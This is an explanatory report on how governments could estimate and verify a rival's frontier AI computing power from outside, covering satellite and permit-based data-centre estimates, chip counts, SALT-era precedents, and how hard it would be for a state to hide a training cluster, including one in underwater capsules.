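# Verifying frontier AI activity between rival states, and the concealment of military uses

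## What does a government need to know about a rival's frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A general-purpose model can write computer code, translate a contract and answer a medical exam question, while older AI systems each did one job. This breadth makes the technology dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, states that major powers increasingly see frontier AI as a national security priority, and warns of an arms race.

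A government wants to know how much computing power its rival has for AI, what the rival's best models can do, and whether the rival's armed forces and intelligence agencies use them. An outsider can often roughly estimate the computing power, but can less often tell what the models can do and can seldom tell whether the military or intelligence agencies use them. This is because of how developers build and run models.

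### Chips, training and weights

A frontier AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly the model's simulated nerve cells act on one another. In training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The survey puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. In a second stage, post-training, the developer adapts the model to particular work, such as reading medical scans.

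The chips sit in racks in a data centre, connected by fast cables so that thousands can work on one model together. Analysts call their computing power "compute" and measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total computing power.

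Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but a popular service handles requests from millions of people, and newer "reasoning" models use more compute per answer because they work through many intermediate steps first. The same chips can do training or inference, but the pattern of power use differs. In a typical large training run, the chips advance in step, so the whole site's power demand pulses, whereas users send inference requests at all hours and in no order. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter at such a site and detected at least 96% of training runs, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the operator made no attempt to hide them.

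A model's finished weights fit into a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can see what each customer requests and can cut a customer off. Others publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, adapt and run.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or monitor their use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with closed models, whose developers can check customers' identities and watch for misuse. Built-in restrictions do not help much either. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), researchers have undone even protections meant to resist tampering by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples. An army that downloads an open-weight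 model does not have to tell anyone how it uses the model.

The United States and China matter most here. Next are the countries that host large data centres, where a foreign developer can rent chips, and those that supply the hardware, which are Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Netherlands is home to the lithography firm ASML, and South Korea is home to two of the three companies that make the memory these chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI attributed about 1.12 million to China.

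### Capacity, capability and use

The questions can have different answers in a single case. Suppose a company in one of the two leading countries builds a data centre with 50,000 H100-equivalents, trains a commercial chatbot there for ninety days and puts it on sale. A year later, the country's intelligence service signs a contract with the company, and the service's analysts begin using the same model, on the same chips, to sort intercepted messages and draft reports on foreign troop movements.

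The rival sees the capacity most easily. At the ratio that Koopmanschap and Barten use, 50,000 such chips draw about 50 megawatts, and a site of that size needs a large building, a grid connection and cooling equipment that shows up in satellite pictures. The rival can then do some arithmetic. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company keeps the chips working at 40% of that rate, then over ninety days (7.8 million seconds) the site performs

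50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the most powerful models of 2024 used roughly 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. So the rival knows, without being told, that this site could have trained a model with some fifteen times as much. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly favours checking compute, because frontier AI requires it and the hardware is bulky and countable, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and share.

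That figure measures effort, which is a poor guide to the result. Two companies with identical chips can produce models of very different quality because one has better data or methods. The rival has to run the chatbot to find out what it can do. It can buy a subscription and test the version on sale, but companies also run models internally that no outsider has used. *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies these internal models as an area where public knowledge is especially limited. A model's capability can also rise without any change to the building, through further post-training or more compute for each answer.

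Even the company does not fully know what its model can do. The same survey describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results in tests before release do not reliably predict how a model performs in real work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that techniques for examining a model's inner workings are still too weak to prove much about it to another party. The company therefore shares some of the rival's uncertainty about capability, and spying could not remove that part.

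How a rival uses a model is harder still to verify. When intelligence analysts log on to a company's model, the chips and weights stay the same, so nothing changes that a satellite could photograph or a paying customer could notice. The analysts' requests are mixed with those of other customers. Even a perfect test of the model would not show who sends the requests or why, and only the company and its customer have records of that. The intelligence service may instead run a copy of the weights on a modest set of servers at a military site, and its use then no longer involves the original data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that monitoring inference is critical to many policy goals but difficult, because the monitor has to know about all the inference taking place.

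The order from easy to hard has exceptions. When a developer releases a model's weights openly, a rival can test the model directly, so capability can be easier to judge than capacity. But then no one, including the developer, can monitor how others use the model. A defence ministry may also announce a contract, which reveals one use to the rival but leaves any others unknown.

### Intelligence and verification

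Everything the rival has done so far in this example is intelligence gathering, which a government can do on any subject without anyone's consent. Verification is narrower. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines it as "checking that all parties follow agreed-on rules", so it requires an agreement, or at least a declaration, to check against. If the company's government has declared that the site holds 50,000 chips and serves only civilian customers, another state can try to verify both statements. Without a declaration or agreement, a satellite picture of the site is still useful intelligence, but the other state can't use it to verify anything.

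The two activities share many tools. Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by whose cooperation each requires. Satellite images, reports from insiders, and data on electricity, customs and payments need little or no cooperation from the suspected state. Arms-control negotiators call such methods national technical means, although the phrase originally covered satellites and electronic listening rather than informants. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers need the host's permission. Chips that report their own location or workload need an agreement about how manufacturers design them. The methods that need little or no cooperation are available today, but a state can defeat them by disguising a data centre as another heavy user of power or by spreading the chips over many small sites.

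Verification also has to cover what a state has left out of its declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the task in two. The verifier confirms that the declared uses of compute match the declaration, then looks for undeclared ones, whether on spare time at known sites or in hidden data centres. In the example, inspectors might count the chips, go through the logs and find every hour accounted for, but they would again have to rely on intelligence to judge whether there was another cluster elsewhere. Baker and colleagues also point out that third parties find intelligence hard to check. A government that accuses its rival on the basis of an intercepted call must either expose the source or ask others to take its word.

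A state also needs intelligence about rival activities that break no rule. A declassified American study of surveillance under the nuclear arms treaties of the 1970s, available from the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs US spy satellites), distinguishes verification from what it calls warning, the assessment of threats that remain even when the other side complies in full. If an AI agreement limited only the size of training runs, the intelligence service in the example could use its chatbot as much as it liked without violating the agreement, but the rival would still want to know about it.

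### What satellites could count under SALT

Those treaties came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits on nuclear missiles that each could check from space. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It barred both sides from starting new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. It also capped the United States at 44 modern missile submarines with 710 launchers, and the Soviet Union at 62 with 950 (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972).

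Before SALT I was signed, researchers worked hard to find ways to verify an agreement without access to the other side's territory, according to the State Department account in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) notes that the two sides used satellites instead of inspectors to check compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification or impede them by deliberate concealment.

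The method suited missile silos, which take a long time to dig, stay in place and have no civilian purpose. It also suited submarines, which move but are built in shipyards and return to berths. The American delegation put on record that it attached particular importance to the ban on concealment at both places. The method suited mobile land-based launchers less well. The United States had wanted to ban them but withdrew the proposal to get the agreement signed.

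Even a count of silos could mislead. The agreement allowed each side to modernise its missiles but not to turn launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, and the two delegations agreed to limit any increase in a silo's dimensions to 10–15%. Soviet engineers then fitted the much larger SS-19 into slightly enlarged silos built for the older SS-11. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the SALT II Treaty* (1979) records this as a surprise that got round the American safeguards. The committee found that the United States could monitor most of the follow-up treaty's counting rules with high or high-moderate confidence. Monitoring limits on the quality of weapons was "a far more difficult task", though the committee thought most of them manageable.

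Of the three things a government wants to know about a rival's AI, capacity is the most like what the satellites counted, because a large data centre is about as hard to hide as a missile field. But chips can leave a building by lorry, and Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if dangerous models come to need less compute, the sites that matter will shrink until they are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Capability poses the same problem as the SS-19 did, in a worse form. A state has to fly a missile before it can rely on it, and radar can follow the flight, whereas a developer tests a model indoors.

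SALT offers no precedent for verifying how a rival uses its AI. The missile silos of 1972 had no civilian customers, whereas a data centre can serve civilian and military users alike, and a trained model can be copied and run elsewhere. SALT also came with a promise against concealment. The Senate committee valued this promise because it reasoned that, without a treaty, the Soviet Union would have been free to hide its forces far more thoroughly. A similar promise about data centres would have to come out of the talks on AI that the United States and China have begun.

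## How much of a rival's computing power can be seen from outside?

Large data centres are built in plain view, usually over 18 to 30 months. The best-documented public attempt to measure them from outside is by Epoch AI, the non-profit research group whose chip count appeared in the previous section. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts find a site, measure the equipment around it and use the measurements to estimate power and chips. A government has informants and better satellites, so it can presumably do at least as well.

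### Finding the site

Epoch AI's analysts usually start with leads from news reports, company announcements, social media posts and commercial databases, then look for the building in satellite pictures. After learning from the *New York Times* about Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched pictures of Madison County until they found freshly cleared land with large buildings on it. They then compared the buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Free pictures from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, in which one pixel covers ten metres, can show land clearing and new roofs. To count cooling fans, the analysts need commercial pictures with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

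A data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory from above. Epoch AI relies on three features to tell them apart: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. In China the substation is often inside a separate rectangular building, so an analyst used to American sites could overlook it.

Heavy power use does not narrow the search much. *Compute at Scale* (2023) estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, most of which were not used for AI. The United States alone also has 137 cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by a trained imagery analyst who had worked on Epoch AI's project, concludes that satellite images are better for following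 construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one.

Once the analysts have an address, they look for permits. Backup generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and each one's capacity. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak power demand, though less reliably at the largest new sites. Some applications also include blueprints and the number of buildings planned.

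Analysts can use images and documents to check each other. In April 2025 the builder Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were unfinished on 3 April and that the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". In Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre when the company had permits for 15, so anyone relying on the permits alone would have underestimated the power available there.

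### From cooling fans to chips

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and the cooling equipment has to remove it. The size of that equipment therefore gives a rough measure of the site's power. Epoch AI's analysts took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. They then calculate:

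IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing hardware needs. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. To get the power of the whole facility, the analysts multiply IT power by 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless they have better evidence.

One building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. A model based on the towers and fans gave an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion. Cooling capacity is between IT power and total facility power, so if total facility power is 1.2 times IT power, the building's IT power would be between 175 and 210 MW.

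The last step is to divide by the power each chip needs:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. If the operator has disclosed which chip it uses, the calculation is simple division. Usually it has not, so the analysts infer the chip type from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

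Each step adds error. Going by product specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or double the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch AI has found smaller errors in practice. Its estimates were very close in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other reference value, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that value. This range probably overstates the model's accuracy, because the analysts had tuned the model on the same reference data. They estimate that 80% of their IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site they put at 100 MW would usually have between 71 and 140 MW.

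Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and so estimated 1.5 GW for a single building. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such data centre can house tens of thousands of chips. It helps to have more sources. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 MW and settled on 147 MW.

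Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, first in November 2026. The order changes when the sites are ranked by computing power. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's main directory with figures for two Chinese sites from its *Huawei Horinger* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. The last column is calculated by division.

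| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

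Horinger has 18% of the electrical power of Colossus 2 but, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. An analyst who assumed that both sites used the same chips would overestimate Horinger's computing capacity by a factor of about two and a half. The chip researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite pictures reveal little about the type and number of chips, and the table supports them on that point. Epoch AI's estimate of Horinger's capacity in H100-equivalents is only as reliable as its belief that the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C.

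The figures also go out of date quickly. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI expects Fairwater Wisconsin to reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

### Which halls are running

Cooling equipment shows how much power a site could use, but a finished hall may stand idle while the operator installs servers. Thermal cameras on satellites can help show whether a site is running, because working equipment is warmer than its surroundings. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images, released a 3.5-metre resolution image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The company says that heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards clearly showed which parts of the site were active and which were dormant.

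SatVu was advertising its product and did not compare the picture with the operator's records. The choice of site also shows a limit of the method, because Bitcoin machines and AI chips that draw the same power give off the same amount of heat. The camera can therefore show that a hall is in use, but not what it is computing.

Ordinary satellite pictures hold some of the same information. The camera records the different colours a moment apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the image. Epoch AI used these smears to judge that the first building at Horinger was running by June 2025. In March 2026, images showed water vapour above some of that building's cooling towers but none above Building 4, where a crane was still standing. By May, the fans on Building 4 were turning and cars were parked in front, so Epoch AI counted it as operational and raised its estimate for the site from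 19,000 to 41,000 H100-equivalents.

### From chips to training compute

The arithmetic in the previous section converts a number of chips into training compute, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. *Compute at Scale* puts the power capacity of a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip, so the servers at a site with 100,000 H100s would need about 130 MW. That per-chip figure is higher than the round 1 kW used in the previous section, and it covers only the servers. With Epoch AI's allowances for other computing equipment and for cooling, the whole facility would need roughly 175 to 205 MW.

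The earlier example assumed 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, which is roughly what an H100 manages with 16-bit numbers, and 40% utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. On the same assumptions, a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at this site performs

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

This also assumes that every chip works on the same run and that no other site contributes. The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

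| Assumption | Training compute (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 3.5 |
| 30% utilisation | 2.6 |
| 50% utilisation | 4.3 |
| 8-bit numbers | 6.8 |
| 130 MW is the power of the whole facility | 2.2 |
| 130 MW of IT power, with Horinger's chips | 2.1 |
| 130 MW of Nvidia GB200 racks, 16-bit numbers | 6.2 |
| 130 MW of Nvidia GB200 racks, 8-bit numbers | 12.4 |

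Chips process numbers faster when they are stored in fewer bits, but the numbers are less precise. Epoch AI rates the H100 at 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and uses that rate because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's data sheet gives twice that rate, but it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic and that most work cannot use.

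The row for whole-facility power shows the estimate an outsider would make after learning from the electricity company that a site draws 130 MW, but forgetting that some of it goes to cooling. Dividing the 130 MW by Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 to allow for cooling leaves enough power for only about 64,000 H100s.

The figures for newer chips are based on a GB200 rack described in *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024). The rack has 72 chips, draws 130 kW and performs 720 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 4-bit numbers. A thousand racks would draw 130 MW. If we assume that speed halves each time the number of bits doubles, each chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

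So the same 130 MW could support anywhere from 2.1 to 12.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a sixfold range, even if the outsider has measured the power perfectly. Most of the range comes from the type of chip and the numerical precision, neither of which can be seen from orbit. Utilisation can't be seen either, but it matters less. Epoch AI reports that data centres draw 60–80% of their power capacity on average, but this figure can't stand in for utilisation because chips also use power while waiting.

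### American and Chinese records

For American sites, outsiders can check satellite pictures against many public records. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* bases its estimate partly on regulatory filings. In Memphis, the city's electricity company marked two of Colossus's substations on a satellite picture and gave their capacities. The Federation of American Scientists used that picture to infer the capacity of a third substation from its size. The company supported this estimate in May 2025, when it announced that Colossus was receiving 150 MW and had asked for another 150 MW. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reports large new customers. Publicly traded companies must also disclose their capital spending, though they seldom break it down by site. The public record is uneven because states and towns differ in what they publish.

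The evidence on Chinese sites is thinner. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger rests on satellite pictures, the cooling model, company disclosures and what is known about Huawei's chips. For one date, Epoch AI started from a local government notice that Building 2 had completed its acceptance filing around 23 September 2026, and added three months for server installation. It estimated how full the buildings are from a reported occupancy of about 76% for the whole Horinger New Area, which may not hold for Huawei's own halls. For the Ulanqab site, run by the data-centre company VNET, Epoch AI lists neither filings nor company disclosures as a basis for its figures, although VNET has announced the project and described its purpose. Chinese state-owned companies also publish tenders for servers, but Epoch AI lists none as a basis for either estimate.

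Chinese state media publish figures on data centers, but these can be hard to use. *A glimpse of Horinger data center cluster in N China* (Global Times, 2023) reports that the cluster has room for about 950,000 servers. A server may contain eight AI chips or none, and the caption does not give the number of servers installed or the power they need.

The gap matters most for sites that are planned but not yet built. Satellites can photograph finished buildings equally well in either country, but only documents can show how many more the owner intends to add. China can therefore learn about many American plans from public files, while the United States may have to rely on spies or wait until ground is cleared at a site in Inner Mongolia.

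It is not clear how much of either country's compute the public datasets cover. In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that its dataset covered 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 2026 its estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI does not give separate figures for the United States and China. Most of the sites it lists are American, although it accepts smaller ones abroad to balance the list. *Compute at Scale* does not estimate its coverage by country either, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that its count probably misses Chinese facilities. Some of the missing compute will be in ordinary data centres below 100 MW, which attract little news coverage, and some could be in sites that a state has hidden.

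### What the chips are doing, and for whom

Even an exact count of chips would not show whether they are used to train models or to run them. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia for inference, and has no current plans to train models on them. The report relied on unnamed sources, and a satellite picture could not have confirmed it. DeepSeek could also decide later to train models on the chips without altering the building.

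The size of a site also does not limit the size of a training run. A developer can divide a site among many smaller jobs, or combine several sites for one large job. Scher and Thiergart note that Google trained its largest early Gemini model across multiple data centres.

Outsiders often have to guess who uses a site's computing power as well. Epoch AI names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as both the owner and the user of the chips at Ulanqab, but marks both entries "speculative". Some American entries are also uncertain. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of Google's own site in Omaha "speculative" too. At other sites, the owner and the user are different companies. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the former xAI, as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user. Cloud companies and AI developers often keep such rental deals secret.

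ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government lacks the information to know how China uses its compute. It proposes a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like the rules that require banks to identify their clients. American regulators could use such a scheme to learn which Chinese customers rent chips from American cloud companies, but they could not impose it on Huawei or VNET.

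## Could a state hide a large AI project?

Some of the computing power missing from public datasets could belong to a state that wants to keep it secret. On the public evidence, a state could probably hide a cluster of 1,000 AI chips but would find it hard to hide one of 100,000. It is uncertain whether a state could hide a cluster between those sizes. Koopmanschap and Barten compare ways of detecting sites of different sizes and conclude that outsiders cannot rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

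An investigator can search for the data center, or count the chips that factories have made and try to trace where they went. The count limits how large a hidden cluster could be, but it isn't enough to locate one.

### Counting the chips

Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million or so to China as a whole, and the other 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

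A hidden cluster can't contain more chips than are missing, so its size is limited to roughly a million H100-equivalents. A single owner would need every untraced chip in the world in one place to reach that limit, so the largest hidden cluster, if there is one, is presumably much smaller. Still, the limit is too high to be very reassuring, because it is about what Epoch AI estimates for the Stargate site in Abilene, one of the largest in the world. The count only rules out a secret site bigger than almost all the known ones.

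The limit is also uncertain because Koopmanschap and Barten give it in chips without saying whether they mean physical chips or H100-equivalents. By the figures in the previous section, a million chips in Nvidia's GB200 racks would do about as much work as 2.5 million H100s, while a million older chips would do far less. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is. If a company works closely with its government, some of the 15.7 million traced chips could be at a site unknown to outsiders.

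New chips are easier to follow than old ones. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build such a factory secretly today, because it has to be so large and complex. If inspectors followed every chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

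Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than hunt for secret data centres. They rate the feasibility of a register of chip owners and locations as "high", and think governments could set one up in less than a year. But they assume strong political support, and the register would initially depend on what each state chose to report. Millions of chips are already in use, and they know of no central record of the chips' locations.

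### What an observer can see at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare satellites, aircraft and drones, and electricity records. Satellites need nobody's permission, but aircraft and drones need access to the other state's airspace, and getting electricity records requires the power company's help. The table summarises what each could reveal about an undisguised site, assuming that each H100-equivalent draws about 1 kW.

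| H100-equivalents | Power | Satellites | Aircraft and drones | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | Nothing distinctive | Same as millions of ordinary businesses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling looks like a hospital's or hotel's | More detail, but the same cooling equipment | Same as a large hospital or cold store |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment gives the site away | Same, in more detail | Large and constant, but so is a paper mill's use |
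| 100,000 | 100 MW | Easier still | Same, in more detail | Very large, though some cryptocurrency mines use more |

Hiding a site becomes much harder between 1,000 and 10,000 chips. Cooling towers only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, about 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have one, against 3% of smaller buildings. The chips and servers of a 10,000-chip site fit into about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers next to such a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers, which are common on supermarkets and offices, and a site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

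The evidence for the 10,000-chip line comes from a single test. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres. It identified every one above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show where detection starts to fail, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites. They do not report how many ordinary buildings the program mistook for data centres, which would matter a great deal in searching a whole country.

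Disguise makes detection less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten think a 100,000-chip site would be difficult to conceal, but stress that their estimates for disguised sites are very uncertain. Scher and Thiergart, who assume throughout that a well-resourced state is trying to cheat, are more pessimistic. They think a search for secret data centres may be effective if only sites with more than 50,000 chips matter, but that smaller sites would be too easy to hide.

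How much a hidden site matters depends on what it could train. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The next table shows how long an undetected site would need to reach each limit, assuming, as before, 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
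|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A state would need about 100,000 chips to break a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year, and it would have trouble hiding them. A site with 1,000 chips could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and a satellite would probably not reveal the site. As better algorithms reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, agreements would have to lower their limits.

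A secret project with 10,000 chips would also be unable to keep up with the leading developers of 2026 without much better methods. Colossus 2 in Memphis has over a hundred times as much computing power. A state that only wanted to run a model somebody else had trained would need far fewer chips.

### Money, people and signals

A large project could be detected through its spending as well as its buildings and electricity use. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars on AI and potentially billions more to evade inspection. A foreign intelligence service might notice payments on that scale to a chip supplier, but it would still need to find where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten list financial intelligence among the proposed methods but don't estimate how small a purchase it could reveal.

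Proposals for AI agreements also include monitoring where researchers work. Few people have run a very large training project, and their colleagues abroad may notice if several of them leave their jobs around the same time and stop publishing. But researchers also stop publishing when they join a company that keeps its work secret. A change of job could prompt an investigation, but it would be weak evidence of a hidden project.

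An informant can reveal what a site is for, which pictures of the outside cannot. The chance of finding one depends partly on how many people know the site's purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller sites employ fewer people and attract less attention, so human sources become less useful at the same sizes that satellites do. Whistleblower programmes might help, and any agreement could include them.

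Intercepted communications are of limited use for detecting AI training at a single site. The chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training, but this traffic stays on the site's internal network. The outside connection carries only occasional transfers, such as downloads of training data, and a site can operate without one. Sensors can detect vibration and noise from cooling equipment, even when it is underground, but they have to be near the site. They can therefore help confirm a suspicion about a particular place, but are of little use for searching a country.

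Investigators are more likely to find a hidden project if they combine methods that fail for different reasons. A data centre in an ordinary-looking warehouse may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. If it generates its own power, that use won't appear in the electricity company's records, but its generators or fuel supply may be visible.

No public estimate exists of the smallest hidden AI site that an intelligence agency could detect. Koopmanschap and Barten say this depends on what agencies achieve with all these methods together, which is hard to estimate from public information. Any estimate would also be an average. An agency with a well-placed informant might know about a room with 100 chips and still miss a site with 20,000 elsewhere in the same country.

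### Data centres under the sea

A few companies have put data centres in sealed capsules on the seabed, where cold water cools the servers. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could use such capsules to train a frontier model in secret.

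Teague and colleagues considered an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 150 to 200 MW. Microsoft's underwater capsule used 0.24 MW. Even if each new capsule could take 2 MW, more than any independently verified design, a state would need 75 to 100 of them. They think the state could supply the power and remove the heat with existing technology.

Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour. On land, a technician can often fix the problem by cleaning or reconnecting a cable, but a sealed capsule has to come to the surface first. Fewer of Microsoft's servers failed underwater than on land, probably because the capsule contained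 dry nitrogen and no people. But Teague and colleagues do not expect the nitrogen to prevent the faults in optical connections that often disrupt large training runs. A state could install many spare chips and connections, but this would be expensive and involve long delays.

Outsiders would have trouble finding such an underwater cluster once it was running. Ordinary cameras and radar on satellites can't detect objects that deep, and thermal satellites would probably miss the slightly warmer water. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but by the paper's rough estimate they would have to be within 5 to 20 km. That usually means inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so an investigator would probably need sonar to confirm the source.

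Construction is much easier to detect. The cluster would need a pressure-resistant hull similar to a submarine's, and only about 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines. Satellites can watch the shipyards. The cluster also needs a heavy power cable to the shore. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle this kind of power cable. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help find those that stop broadcasting. After construction, repairs would keep bringing ships back to the same place.

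Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would be more likely to put a secret data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Both may be easier to detect than an underwater site once they are running, but the state could build them with far less conspicuous equipment. The calculations are rough, and the team did not test them on a working site. Their conclusion about construction is more secure than their estimates of heat and noise, because it depends mainly on how few shipyards and cable ships can do the work for an underwater site.

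### Training across many small sites

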